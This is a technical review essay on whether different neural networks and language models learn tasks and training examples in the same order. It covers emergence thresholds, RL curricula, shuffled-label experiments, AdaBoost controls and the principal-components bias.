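$$t_{\text{fixed}} = \min\{t : a(t) > \theta\}, \qquad t_{\text{relative}} = \min\{t : a(t) \ge \alpha \max_s a(s)\}.$$

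Liu and colleagues tried two versions of each on the same 36 pairs of models. The last column converts the mean correlation with the formula above:

| Definition of emergence | Mean ρ | Lowest | Highest | Task pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 84% |
| Above 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 80% |
| Half of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 68% |
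| 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 67% |

With relative thresholds, models still agree on learning order more than expected by chance on average, but a third of task pairs switch order. For Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2 13B, the correlation under either relative threshold is below 0.1 and not significantly different from zero.

The paper's explanation is that a weak model can pass a relative threshold without being able to do the task. On a multiple-choice test with five options, a weak model that guesses throughout training might score around 20%, with a best score of 24%. If the threshold is half the model's best score, it needs only 12%, so the task counts as learned at the first checkpoint. A strong model that eventually scores 90% must reach 45%, which may take hundreds of billions of tokens. The same task then comes first in the weak model's learning order and late in the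 strong model's.

Liu and colleagues add that a stronger model may never satisfy the relative criterion. This cannot happen under their own definition, because every model reaches half of its best score by the time it reaches the best score itself. The first part of the explanation is sound, however, and it makes a prediction that one can check. Switching to a relative threshold should reduce agreement most when one model is much stronger than the other. These are averages of the paper's correlations for individual pairs:

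| Models compared | Number of pairs | Fixed, 50% | Relative, half of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia with Pythia | 3 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| OLMo with OLMo | 6 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| OLMo with Pythia | 12 | 0.81 | 0.38 |

Agreement fell most between OLMo and Pythia models, as predicted, since the OLMo models are newer and had over three times as many training tokens in the period studied. But unequal strength doesn't fully explain the falls, because agreement between OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, which are the same size, fell from 0.92 to 0.70, while agreement between the smallest and largest Pythia models fell only from 0.82 to 0.75.

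Evanson, Lakretz and King also used a relative threshold, and they found an average rank correlation of 0.74 between copies of GPT-2. The copies were the same size, and the analysis excluded tests on which any copy ended at chance. Relative thresholds can therefore produce strong agreement when models are about equally capable and have learned the tasks.

Fixed thresholds have a weakness of their own. Because unmastered tasks tie for last place, two models that merely fail the same tasks will appear to share an order. Suppose that both models fail the same fraction $f$ of the tasks and learn the others in unrelated orders. For a large set of tasks, Spearman's correlation is

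$$\rho = \frac{1 - f^3 - (1-f)^3}{1 - f^3}.$$

If $f$ is 0.4, the correlation is 0.77, almost as high as the reported means. Under a relative threshold, this last group mostly disappears, because a model that gets even a few answers right receives a date for the task. Some of the gap between 0.8 and 0.5 could therefore come from shared failures.

One result suggests that shared failures explain only part of the agreement. Lowering the fixed threshold from 80% to 50% leaves fewer tasks in last place, which should reduce agreement that comes from failure alone. Instead, the mean correlation over the 36 pairs rose from 0.82 to 0.86. The evidence is indirect because a lower threshold may also make the lists of failed tasks more alike. Recalculating the correlations over only the tasks that both models mastered would be a better test.

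Lucky guesses can also affect the dates. Several logic tasks have two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%, although the paper describes its fixed thresholds as above chance for all tasks. Each of these tests has only 12 questions, so a model that guesses has a 2% chance of getting at least ten right, which is enough to pass 80%. Over 20 checkpoints, the chance of this happening at least once is about one in three if the guesses are independent. Requiring success at three checkpoints in a row largely removes this problem, and the mean correlation remains 0.79.

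Fixed and relative thresholds measure different things. Suppose a model's accuracy on two tasks rises at the same time, to 90% on one and 60% on the other. A fixed threshold of 50% dates the first task earlier because the model ends up better at it, while a relative threshold gives both tasks the same date. Fixed thresholds show which abilities become usable first, which someone monitoring a training run needs to know. But they mix the timing of learning with how hard the task still is at the end of training, so a correlation of 0.8 is weaker evidence of shared timing than it looks.

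### Composite tasks and their parts

Composite tasks allow a more specific test, because the experimenters know which simpler tasks each one combines. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for example, combines changing a word's form with changing its case. Liu and colleagues found that the composite emerged no earlier than any of its parts in 54 of 76 cases. It emerged before one part in 19 cases, which they call weak inversions, and before both parts in the remaining three, which they call strong inversions.

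If a composite and its two parts emerged in random order without ties, the composite would be equally likely to come last, in the middle or first, so each position would account for about 25 of the 76 cases. The observed counts are far from even, and the clearest difference is the small number of strong inversions.

The figure of 54 still overstates the support, because ties count as the expected order. A composite that the model never learns also counts, because it automatically comes after its parts or ties with them for last place. Twelve of the 38 listed composites end with spelling a word backwards, and the models usually scored zero on such tasks throughout training. If the same proportion applies to the 76 cases, about 24 of the 54 successes were guaranteed, and 30 of the other 52 cases (58%) were in the expected order. This estimate is rough because the paper doesn't explain why it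 counts 76 cases when it lists 38 composites.

All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter, and the way the tests present this skill may explain them. In the simple task, the model receives a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", and must answer "t". In the composites, it receives a single word, such as "AFGHANISTAN", and must answer "a". The simple task may therefore be harder than the composites. An inversion doesn't prove that a model learned a composite without its parts, because a simple task is only one way of testing a skill.

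### Mathematical skills and the school curriculum

In *From Next-Token to Mathematics*, Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2024) tested whether language models learn mathematics in the order schools teach it, from simple to complex. They generated problems for 44 skills from the Common Core, a set of American school standards, covering kindergarten to eighth grade. The order in which models learned the skills during pretraining correlated measurably with the order in the curriculum, although the training data came in random order. Ai2, which develops OLMo, describes the pattern in *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) as simple arithmetic first, then algebra.

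Pythia-12B learned maths skills only partly in the order schools teach them. After 28,000 training steps, it did best on addition and subtraction within 5, a kindergarten skill. By step 57,000, it did about as well on two first-grade skills, which involve short word problems with numbers up to 20. Around the middle of training, it began to master a sixth-grade skill, evaluating expressions with squares, cubes and other powers. Only seven of the 44 skills reached 30% accuracy, so the model learned this sixth-grade skill while failing many from lower grades. It may have learned the skill by memorising common squares and cubes.

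A match with the curriculum doesn't show that models learn skills in the same order as each other. Later grades use larger numbers and longer calculations, so any learner that finds those harder will roughly follow the curriculum. Two models could both do this and still learn the skills within each grade in different orders.

Finished models can have very different mathematical strengths. Mishra and colleagues compared models available in 2024, including Gemma 7B and phi-2, which had almost the same overall accuracy (62% and 63%). Gemma 7B scored 94% on multiplying multi-digit numbers and phi-2 scored 22%, but on comparing fractions Gemma 7B scored 19% and phi-2 scored 90%. If both models had followed a single path, their similar overall accuracy would have meant similar scores on each skill. One model was better than the other at every skill in only 23% of all pairs. Small random errors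 could have lowered that percentage considerably, but they cannot explain gaps of 70 points.

### Learning order in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often train models further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and the training algorithm strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answers and rewards only correct ones. This training therefore doesn't correct specific mistakes in a failed attempt, unlike pretraining, where every word of the text provides feedback.

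This difference gives easy problems an advantage. Suppose that a problem requires a number of steps and a model gets each step right with the same probability:

| Chance of getting one step right | 2 steps | 4 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% | practically 0 |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 37% |

At first, only the short problems produce enough rewards to learn from. Practising them makes each step more reliable, so the model can begin to solve slightly longer problems. The 200-step problems remain almost impossible until the model has nearly perfected the short ones.

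Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed this process mathematically in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. Their simplified transformer can perform each step perfectly from the start and only has to learn which step to apply next. They proved that it can learn short problems from rewards for final answers alone. Beyond a critical length, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small, so a model trained only on long problems learns almost nothing.

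With a mixture of lengths, the model learns from short to long without any schedule. The pace depends on the ratio between one length and the next:

$$R = \frac{L_{k+1}}{L_k}$$

Here $L_k$ is the number of steps at difficulty level $k$. If $R$ is small, the next level begins to produce rewards before the current one stops being useful, and progress is steady, but if $R$ is large, progress stalls for a long time and then jumps. Huang and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. The models progressed steadily to longer numbers when the lengths were closely spaced, but when the gaps were large, they succeeded on the longer numbers late and suddenly, or not at all.

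Training on easy problems can also help a model learn problems it otherwise could not. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model had to find paths through branching structures. After training on an equal mix of four difficulty levels, it learned to solve all of them, including problems it could not solve before this training. The paper suggests that easy problems teach reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end and then going back. The model can then search among combinations of these skills instead of all possible sequences of words.

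Both studies order problems of one type by difficulty, and models rewarded for correct answers almost unavoidably learn easier problems before harder ones. The studies give little reason to expect separately trained models to also learn different skills of similar difficulty in the same order. Testing that would require repeated reinforcement learning runs with many saved checkpoints, compared task by task as Liu and colleagues did for pretraining.

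## Testing whether the order comes from the data or the learner

A shared learning order could come from the data, if some pictures are such typical examples of their class that any learning method would get them right first. It could also come from the networks, if gradient descent imposes the same sequence on whatever it learns. One can separate these explanations by changing either the data or the learner and keeping the other fixed. If the network alone determined the order, copies of a network would share an order on every dataset. Other kinds of learner would follow the networks' order if the data alone determined it. Hacohen and colleagues tested both predictions and found that neither held.

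### Artificial data without a shared order

Hacohen and colleagues trained 100 copies of the small VGG network on 1,200 pictures of Gabor patches, which are blurred spots filled with stripes. The 12 classes combined three colours with four stripe directions, and the patches varied in size and position within each class. The copies reached similar accuracy but did not learn the pictures in a common order. The distribution of TP-agreement, the share of copies that classify a picture correctly, had a single peak that moved towards 1 and widened during training. Two peaks partly formed on the test pictures, but only at the end of training.

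Ambiguous pictures may explain some of this. The four classes have stripe directions 45° apart, but the stripes in a picture can be up to 30° off their class's direction, so neighbouring classes overlap. If these deviations are evenly spread, half of the pictures fit two classes equally well, and a network that hasn't memorised them can do no better than chance at choosing between the two.

The other artificial dataset has two classes of random points with 3,072 coordinates, the same as the number of colour values in a CIFAR picture. Each coordinate has a mean of 0 in one class and 0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The team trained 100 fully connected networks on these points, and the TP-agreement scores resembled those of random answers with the same accuracy.

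The classes are not too similar to tell apart. They overlap almost completely in any one coordinate, but their centres are $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$ standard deviations apart, so an ideal classifier would be right 99.7% of the time. A linear classifier, which gives each coordinate a weight and adds up the results, shows how networks can learn such data and still make independent errors. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between its weights and the ideal ones, its accuracy is

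$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.1\sqrt{3072}\times c\right) \approx \Phi(2.77\,c),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. An accuracy of 70% requires a $c$ of only 0.19. Within a class, the part of the score that two such classifiers have in common then accounts for about $c^2$, or 4%, of the variation between examples. Each classifier's own random weights determine the rest, so the two succeed on largely different examples.

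Random points lack the structure of photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are related and a few underlying features explain much of the variation. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (2019) tested whether this structure affects which examples networks learn in common. It repeated the experiment of Arpit and colleagues, who trained 100 networks for one epoch each, and confirmed that nearly every network gets the same CIFAR-10 pictures right and the same ones wrong. Artificial data showed a similar split if a few hidden variables generated the inputs, but not if every input value was independent random noise. In both cases a fixed network, larger than the networks being trained, supplied the labels, so both datasets had a rule to learn.

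### Shuffled labels

Another test is to keep the photographs but shuffle their labels, so that the two are no longer related. Hacohen and colleagues did this with the 2,500 small-mammal pictures and trained 100 copies of the small VGG network on them. The copies memorised the training pictures, reaching 100% accuracy, but stayed at chance on the test pictures. The distribution of TP-agreement again had a single hump.

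Their bimodality score, which is near 0 for two peaks and 2 for a bell curve, was at least 1.07 on the training pictures and 1.35 on the test pictures, compared with at most 0.22 with the true labels. The team had also removed dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, because networks with dropout struggle to memorise. Removing it probably doesn't explain the difference, since the two peaks remained when the team varied dropout with the true labels.

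The scores also show that the copies were not completely independent. If all pictures are equally hard and $N$ networks answer independently with accuracy $p$, then with $q = 1-p$ the expected score is

$$\underbrace{3+\frac{1-6pq}{Npq}}_{\text{kurtosis}}-\underbrace{\frac{1-4pq}{Npq}}_{\text{skewness}^2}-1 \;=\; 2-\frac{2}{N}.$$

If all pictures were equally hard, the expected score for 100 networks would be 1.98 at any accuracy. A flat histogram scores 0.8. The lowest scores, 1.07 and 1.35, lie between these values, so some pictures were probably easier than others even with shuffled labels. The evidence is weaker for the training pictures, because the score becomes erratic when nearly every network gets nearly every picture right.

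Arpit and colleagues also found that differences in difficulty between examples exceeded chance when they kept the pictures but randomised the labels. They took this as a sign that the networks still used some shared patterns. The differences were no larger than chance would produce when they replaced the pictures with random pixels. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* found no particularly easy or hard pictures under shuffled labels, even after training the networks to an accuracy comparable to that with true labels. The two findings on shuffled labels can both be true if shuffling leaves modest differences in difficulty but no pictures that every network gets right early.

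### The dispute over shuffled labels

Pliushch and colleagues disagree with the claim that the shared order disappears when the labels are random. When they trained five copies of DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 with random labels, accuracy and agreement rose more slowly than with the true labels, but agreement was still clearly above the least overlap possible at that accuracy. They conclude that the order comes from the images and doesn't depend on the labels.

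The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Hacohen and colleagues | Pliushch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 100 small VGG | 5 DenseNet121 |
| Training pictures | 2,500 small mammals, 5 classes | 50,000 from CIFAR-10, 10 classes |
| Initial learning rate | 0.05 | 0.001 (0.1 with true labels) |
| Measure | Shape of the TP-agreement histogram | Pictures all five get right, as a share of those any gets right |
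| Evidence of a shared order | Two peaks | Agreement above the lower bound |

The last row may explain much of the disagreement, because networks can fail one test and pass the other. Suppose that accuracy is 50% and that pictures differ moderately in difficulty, so that the histogram of their success rates $p$ is a single broad hump with density $6p(1-p)$. For 100 networks, the bimodality score would be about 1.14, close to the lowest value that Hacohen and colleagues report. For five networks, the strict agreement measure would be 12%, compared with 3% for independent networks and a lower bound of 0. One team could therefore correctly report a single hump while the other correctly reported agreement well above its baseline.

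The random-label result therefore supports some common order, but not one as strong as with the true labels. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, found large differences between CIFAR-10 networks that had memorised random labels. They trained two copies of VGG11 with different seeds, one VGG13 and one ResNet32, all to 100% training accuracy. For each class, they generated realistic pictures that one network assigned most strongly to that class, and showed them to the other networks. The networks' predictions were very similar if they had trained on the true labels and very different if they had trained on random ones, even between the two copies of VGG11. The experiment compared the networks only after training, so they could still have memorised the training pictures in a similar order.

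Gu and Tresp also trained ten copies of VGG11 on each kind of label. With true labels, accuracy rose along nearly the same curve in every copy, but with random labels the curves clearly differed. Pliushch and colleagues compared networks at the same epoch, so such differences in speed may have led them to underestimate how much order networks share under random labels.

Settling the dispute would require training both architectures on both datasets at both learning rates, and calculating both measures from the same runs at equal accuracy. It would also require shuffling the labels differently for different groups of networks. If all the networks shared one shuffling, a picture might be easy to memorise because several similar pictures happened to receive the same label. All the networks would then learn it early, partly because of the labels. If groups with different shufflings still learned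 the same pictures first, the pictures alone would be responsible.

### A learner that is not a neural network

To change the learner, Hacohen and colleagues used AdaBoost, which trains weak classifiers one after another and combines their votes. Each new classifier gives more weight to the examples that the previous one got wrong. The team trained up to 100 linear classifiers this way on CIFAR-10. Accuracy grows as AdaBoost adds classifiers, so each picture again has an accessibility score, which measures how early the learner gets it right.

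These scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with those of 100 small VGG networks. In a second version, AdaBoost received features from the second-to-last layer of Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, instead of raw pixels. AdaBoost became far more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05. Results were similar on several smaller sets of pictures. By comparison, two different network architectures on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.83.

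AdaBoost with raw pixels was much less accurate than the networks, which could lower the correlation. If it never learns most of the pictures, their scores are all low and the order among them is mostly noise. But low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since AlexNet and ResNet-50 differ by about 20 percentage points on ImageNet and still correlate at 0.87. The use of linear classifiers can't be the whole explanation either, because the small VGG network still learned roughly the same pictures first without its non-linear operations.

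A more serious problem is that AdaBoost trains each new classifier with more weight on the examples the previous one misclassified, while ordinary training samples all examples equally. Wu and colleagues found that showing networks the hardest pictures first changes their learning order, so the reweighting may explain part of the difference in AdaBoost's order. A fairer control would be a non-neural method that improves gradually without reweighting, or a network trained with AdaBoost's weights.

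The second version doesn't isolate the effect of the learner either, because it also changes the data. AdaBoost received features from a trained network, while the VGG networks received pixels. A picture that is hard to recognise from pixels may be easy to classify from these features. Training neural networks on the same features would show how much of the drop to 0.05 comes from AdaBoost.

The AdaBoost results therefore show that a learner can learn CIFAR-10 pictures in a different order from networks, but they don't show which property of networks causes the difference. Choshen and colleagues compared neural language models with 5-gram models, which serve as a similar control for grammar and also matched the networks poorly.

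### Pictures that shallow models can classify

Mangalam and Prabhu (2019), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Shallow Learnable Examples First?*, reached what looks like the opposite result. They first trained two older kinds of classifier to completion. One was a support vector machine, which separates classes by a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, and the other was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They then trained a deep network and, after every training step, compared its accuracy on the test pictures that the shallow model got right with its accuracy on the rest:

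$$R = \frac{\text{network's accuracy where the shallow model is right}}{\text{network's accuracy where the shallow model is wrong}}$$

An untrained network has a ratio of about 1. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the ratio rose quickly to a sharp peak, sometimes in less than a fifth of an epoch, and then fell slowly to a value above 1. Mangalam and Prabhu conclude that deep networks first learn the pictures that shallow models can classify, and then learn harder ones.

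The early rise in the ratio is good evidence for this, but the later decline is weak evidence, because a ratio of two accuracies has to approach 1 as both approach 100%. If the network is right on 30% of one group and 10% of the other, the ratio is 3. Once it is right on 95% and 85%, the gap has only halved, from 20 percentage points to 10, but the ratio has fallen to 1.12.

The result is consistent with the AdaBoost experiment on raw pixels. A correlation of 0.35 means that pictures AdaBoost learns early tend to be ones that networks learn early. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of pairs of pictures come in the same order for both learners. Hacohen and colleagues also note that networks learned most of the pictures that AdaBoost learned. Mangalam and Prabhu divided the pictures into only two groups, so they could find a clear tendency even if the order within each group was completely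 different. They also used fully trained shallow models, which have no learning order to compare.

The correlation of 0.05 is harder to reconcile with their result, but it involves features that their shallow models didn't have. Their own data also show that the order of difficulty isn't the same for every model. On every dataset except MNIST, each fully trained deep network misclassified some test pictures that the less accurate shallow model got right.

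### Changing only the training algorithm

AdaBoost differs from a neural network in too many ways for a comparison of the two to show what produces the order. Changing only the network's training algorithm is a narrower test. Hacohen and colleagues still saw two peaks with three common algorithms, but all three are variants of gradient descent that came into use before 2015. Muon, a newer algorithm that has spread because it trains networks faster, rescales each update so that all directions in a layer's weights change at a similar speed.

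*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version of the Muon optimiser mathematically. In deep networks without non-linear operations, gradient descent learns a simple solution first and adds complexity in stages. Muon skips the plateaus between these stages and does not follow the same simple-to-complex order. The paper's experiments also suggest that networks trained with Muon have more trouble finding structure that several tasks share.

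*From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) qualifies this result. A network trained with Muon learns features in parallel when each gradient is computed from all the data, but the random noise of small batches makes it learn them in sequence again, starting with the dominant ones. Practitioners usually train on batches, so Muon may disrupt the sequence less in practice than the theory suggests.

Both papers show that the learner can determine whether features are learned one after another, even with the same network and data. They study features in simplified models rather than the order in which classifiers learn individual pictures. Measuring accessibility scores for image classifiers trained with Muon would show whether that order changes too.

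### Do image statistics predict the order?

If the pictures alone determined the order, it should be possible to predict it from them without training a network. Pliushch and colleagues tested four image properties as predictors: entropy (how varied the pixel values are within small windows), the number of uniform regions, the total strength of the edges, and the share of frequency components needed to reconstruct the image. At each epoch, they averaged each property over the pictures that all five networks classified correctly, then correlated this average with the strict agreement measure over the course of training.

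On Pascal, a collection of photographs that may each show several kinds of object, the correlation for entropy was 0.88. The networks first agreed on photographs with low entropy, few regions and large objects. As they agreed on more photographs, the average number of labels per photograph rose from about 1.1 to 1.4. They also tended to agree later on photographs in which people need longer to find the objects.

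The direction reversed on ImageNet and on KTH-TIPS2b, a collection of close-up photographs of materials. Networks agreed first on pictures with higher entropy and more regions, although the effect on ImageNet was small. On CIFAR-10, average entropy barely changed from about 6.5. Low entropy therefore doesn't make a picture easy in general. Pliushch and colleagues suggest that networks rely on texture, which would explain why the ImageNet result resembles the one for KTH-TIPS2b, and that Pascal differs because its objects are less often centred and have more background around them. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it would need testing on new datasets.

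Even the correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares two curves over time instead of comparing pictures. Agreement rises during training, so any average that also drifts upwards will correlate with it, however small the drift:

| | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 30 | Epoch 40 | Correlation with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | |
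| Average entropy, large drift | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Average entropy, tiny drift | 4.000 | 4.001 | 4.002 | 4.003 | 1 |

In the last row of these invented numbers, entropy barely predicts when a network will learn a picture, yet the correlation is perfect. Neighbouring epochs also involve mostly the same pictures, so 150 epochs give far fewer than 150 independent observations, and the usual significance tests make chance trends look convincing. On Pascal, agreement jumped each time the learning rate dropped, which was every 50 epochs, so it would correlate with anything else that jumped at those times.

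For several properties on Pascal, the average also changed direction during training, first falling and then rising. The team left the first five epochs out of its plots because early predictions are mostly random. With ResNet50 in place of DenseNet121, the correlations on Pascal were weaker, and the one for frequency components disappeared. A better test would correlate each picture's entropy with the epoch at which networks learn it, separately within each class, and then check the relation on pictures that weren't used to find it.

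### How data and learner combine

Agreement between networks doesn't by itself show that the order comes from the data. Pliushch and colleagues attribute the order to the data because agreement persisted across architectures and batch sizes, but all their networks were convolutional and learned by variants of gradient descent. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* shows examples of tokens whose loss drops at nearly the same time in three language model training runs with different seeds, and attributes the timing mainly to the tokens. The runs rule out the seed as the main cause, but they shared an architecture and training algorithm, which could also affect the timing.

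The evidence that the data matter is stronger than the evidence that the learner matters. Separate teams found that the difference between easy and hard examples largely disappears when labels are random, and two of them found the same for unstructured artificial inputs. A clear difference required both structured images and a learnable rule. The evidence that the learner matters comes mainly from AdaBoost, which is an imperfect control, and from the theory of the Muon optimizer.

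An example's difficulty therefore depends on the rest of the dataset and the learner as well as on the example itself. Hacohen and colleagues found that the same example can be easy in one dataset and hard in another. Kwok and colleagues found that switching between VGG and ResNet changed the difficulty of individual pictures more than making a ResNet deeper did. The pictures whose difficulty changed least between networks were visibly easier than those whose difficulty changed most, so the learner seems to matter more for hard pictures.

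## Why gradient descent learns some patterns first

Gradient descent fits the directions in which the data vary most before it fits the others. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2022) proved this for networks without non-linear operations and called it the PC-bias. The PC-bias also explains part, but not all, of the shared learning order in ordinary networks.

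### One linear layer

A linear layer takes a picture as a list of pixel values and multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$ to get one score per class. If the columns of $X$ are the training pictures and the columns of $Y$ are the correct answers, the squared-error loss and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert WX - Y\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L} = W\,XX^\top - Y X^\top.$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ describes how pixels vary together. Because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, the best weight for one pixel depends on the weights of the others. Using principal components as coordinates removes this dependence. The first component is the direction in pixel space along which the pictures vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. In these coordinates, $XX^\top$ has non-zero entries only on its diagonal,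 and the entry $d_j$ measures how much the pictures vary along component $j$.

Each component's weight $w_j$ then changes independently of the others. With step size $\mu$, and with $m_j$ for how strongly component $j$ goes together with the labels, one step of gradient descent is

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \mu\,(d_j w_j - m_j).$$

The weight stops changing when it reaches its optimum, $w_j^* = m_j/d_j$. Subtracting the optimum from both sides gives

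$$w_j^{(t+1)} - w_j^* = (1-\mu d_j)\,\bigl(w_j^{(t)} - w_j^*\bigr).$$

Every step multiplies the gap by the same factor, and that factor is smaller for components with more variation.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by $L$ matrices in turn. Their product is a single matrix, so the network can't compute anything that one layer can't. Training is more complicated, though, because the gradient for each matrix depends on all the others.

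Hacohen and Weinshall showed that these dependencies almost cancel if the layers are wide. The layers above and below a given layer affect its contribution through two further matrices, whose entries are sums over many random weights. With suitably scaled starting weights, the sums on the diagonal are close to 1 and the others are close to 0. For a layer of 1,024 neurons, the off-diagonal sums typically miss 0 by about $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or 3%. Multiplying by such a matrix changes almost nothing, so each of the $L$ layers contributes roughly the same step as a single linear layer would. After $t$ steps, the weight on component $j$ of the combined matrix is

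$$w_j^{(t)} \approx \lambda_j^t\, w_j^{(0)} + (1-\lambda_j^t)\, w_j^*, \qquad \lambda_j = 1-\mu d_j L,$$

where $w_j^{(0)}$ is the starting weight. The steps must be small enough to keep $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 1. With a step size of 0.01 and two layers, the share of the gap that training has closed is:

| Variation along the component | $\lambda$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
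|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 10$ | 0.80 | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| $d = 1$ | 0.98 | 18% | 64% | 87% |

The weaker component needs about 110 steps to get as far as the stronger one gets in ten.

The result holds with high probability and a small error if the hidden layers are wide enough, the steps are small enough and training is still in its early stage. It also assumes squared-error loss and gradients computed from all the data. Later in training, the matrix that represents the layers above drifts from its starting form. A second theorem shows that the speed of each component still depends on $d_j$ then, but through a more complicated formula. In simulations with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the drift began shortly before the networks reached their best test accuracy.

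### Why the seed does not change the ranking

The seed sets the starting weight $w_j^{(0)}$, which does not appear in $\lambda_j$. If two networks differ only in their seed, the difference between their weights on component $j$ is multiplied by $\lambda_j$ at every step, so they agree soonest on the components they learn fastest. In the example above, ten steps leave 11% of the original difference on the strong component and 82% on the weak one.

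Depth doesn't change the ranking either. $L$ multiplies every $d_j$ equally, so a deeper network learns the patterns in the same order, but faster. Random samples from the same source also have nearly the same principal components, which fits the earlier finding that networks share a learning order even when they have no training images in common.

The formula ranks directions, while a learning order ranks pictures. To connect the two, take the same two components, starting weights of 0 and optimal weights of 1 and 3. Picture P has the values 2 and −0.2 on the components, and picture Q has −1 and 1. A positive score is correct for both:

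| Step | Weight on strong component | Weight on weak component | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 1.68 | −0.34 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.78 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 1.48 | 1.60 |

The strong component points to the right class for P, so the network classifies P correctly from the first step. For Q, the strong component points to the wrong class, so the network gets Q right only at step 20, when the weak component outweighs it. By step 100, Q scores higher than P, so a picture the network learns late isn't necessarily borderline once training is done.

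### Evidence from linear and ordinary networks

Hacohen and Weinshall tested the formula on ten five-layer linear networks trained to tell cats from dogs. They used a more common loss function, random batches and layers narrower than the theory requires. Weights on the larger components still reached their optimum sooner, and differences between the networks in these weights also disappeared sooner. The optimal weights for large components tend to be small, so they have less distance to cover, but the order remained after the team corrected for this.

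Linear networks also share a learning order. When Hacohen and colleagues replaced the non-linear operations in 100 copies of their small VGG network with linear ones, accuracy on the small-mammal pictures fell from 56% to 43%. The linear copies agreed even more closely than the ordinary ones, with a bimodality score of at most 0.06 compared with 0.22. The comparison of architectures showed that ordinary networks first learn roughly what these linear ones learn, and then learn more.

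Hacohen and Weinshall later found a correlation of 0.85 between the accessibility scores of linear and non-linear networks. This suggests that the same bias shapes the learning order in both, but they might also learn the same pictures early for some other reason. A more direct measure is the number of principal components that a linear classifier needs to classify a picture correctly. For cats and dogs, this number had a correlation of −0.93 with accessibility in non-linear networks, which means the networks tended to learn pictures earlier if they needed only the first few components.

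The team also tested non-linear networks on images rebuilt from only the largest components. Accuracy peaked after a few epochs and then fell when the images used one or ten components, but kept rising for longer when they used 100 or 1,000. The networks therefore rely most on the largest components early in training and use the others later.

For non-linear networks, the mathematical support covers only the start of training in a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. It also requires that only the first layer is trained and that the data and starting weights are symmetric around zero.

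### Removing the bias by whitening

Whitening rescales data so that they vary equally in every direction. It rotates the pictures onto their principal components, divides each component by its standard deviation and rotates the result back. This makes all the $d_j$ equal, so the weights on all components approach their optimum at the same rate.

Whitening is a clean test for a linear network because it changes the path by which the network reaches a classifier but not which classifiers it can represent. If the weights started at exactly 0, every score on the whitened data would have its final sign from the first step, so the network would classify pictures P and Q correctly immediately. With random starting weights, the network learns a picture late mainly because those weights happened to push its score the wrong way, and the pictures affected differ from seed to seed.

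Hacohen and Weinshall trained two groups of ten two-layer linear networks on natural images, and two more groups on whitened images, in which all principal components have equal variance. The correlation between the groups' learning orders was very high on natural images and far lower on whitened ones. In linear networks, the shared order therefore depends heavily on the PC-bias, the tendency to learn faster along principal components with higher variance.

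The effect was much smaller in VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The correlation between two groups of ten networks fell only slightly over all pictures, but it fell by half for the fastest-learned fifth. Hacohen and Weinshall conclude that the PC-bias dominates early learning and that other factors gradually take over.

The fall by half may exaggerate the difference between early and late learning, because noise lowers a correlation more when the scores cover a narrow range. For example, if whitening added noise of the same variance to every picture's score and lowered the overall correlation from 0.99 to 0.95, that noise would lower the correlation from 0.91 to 0.66 in a subset whose true scores have a tenth of the variance. The experiment with rebuilt test pictures avoids this problem and also suggests a stronger bias early in training.

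Whatever keeps the order largely intact in whitened VGG-19 networks must be something other than the PC-bias.

### Smooth and simple functions first

One possible explanation is spectral bias. Rahaman and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks fit the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency parts. Frequency here means how quickly the correct output changes as the input changes, not the amount of fine detail in a picture. If spectral bias explains the order, networks should learn an example late when nearby inputs have different labels, because separating them takes a boundary with many bends.

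Hacohen and Weinshall confirmed this on points in a plane, with a class boundary built from waves of different frequencies. The number of waves needed to classify a point correlated at −0.93 with its accessibility. Such frequencies aren't known for photographs, so they instead used the share of a picture's nearest neighbours that had the same label. When they measured nearness in pixels, this share correlated at 0.46 with accessibility for pictures of small mammals, but the correlation was nearly zero for a larger set of ImageNet pictures.

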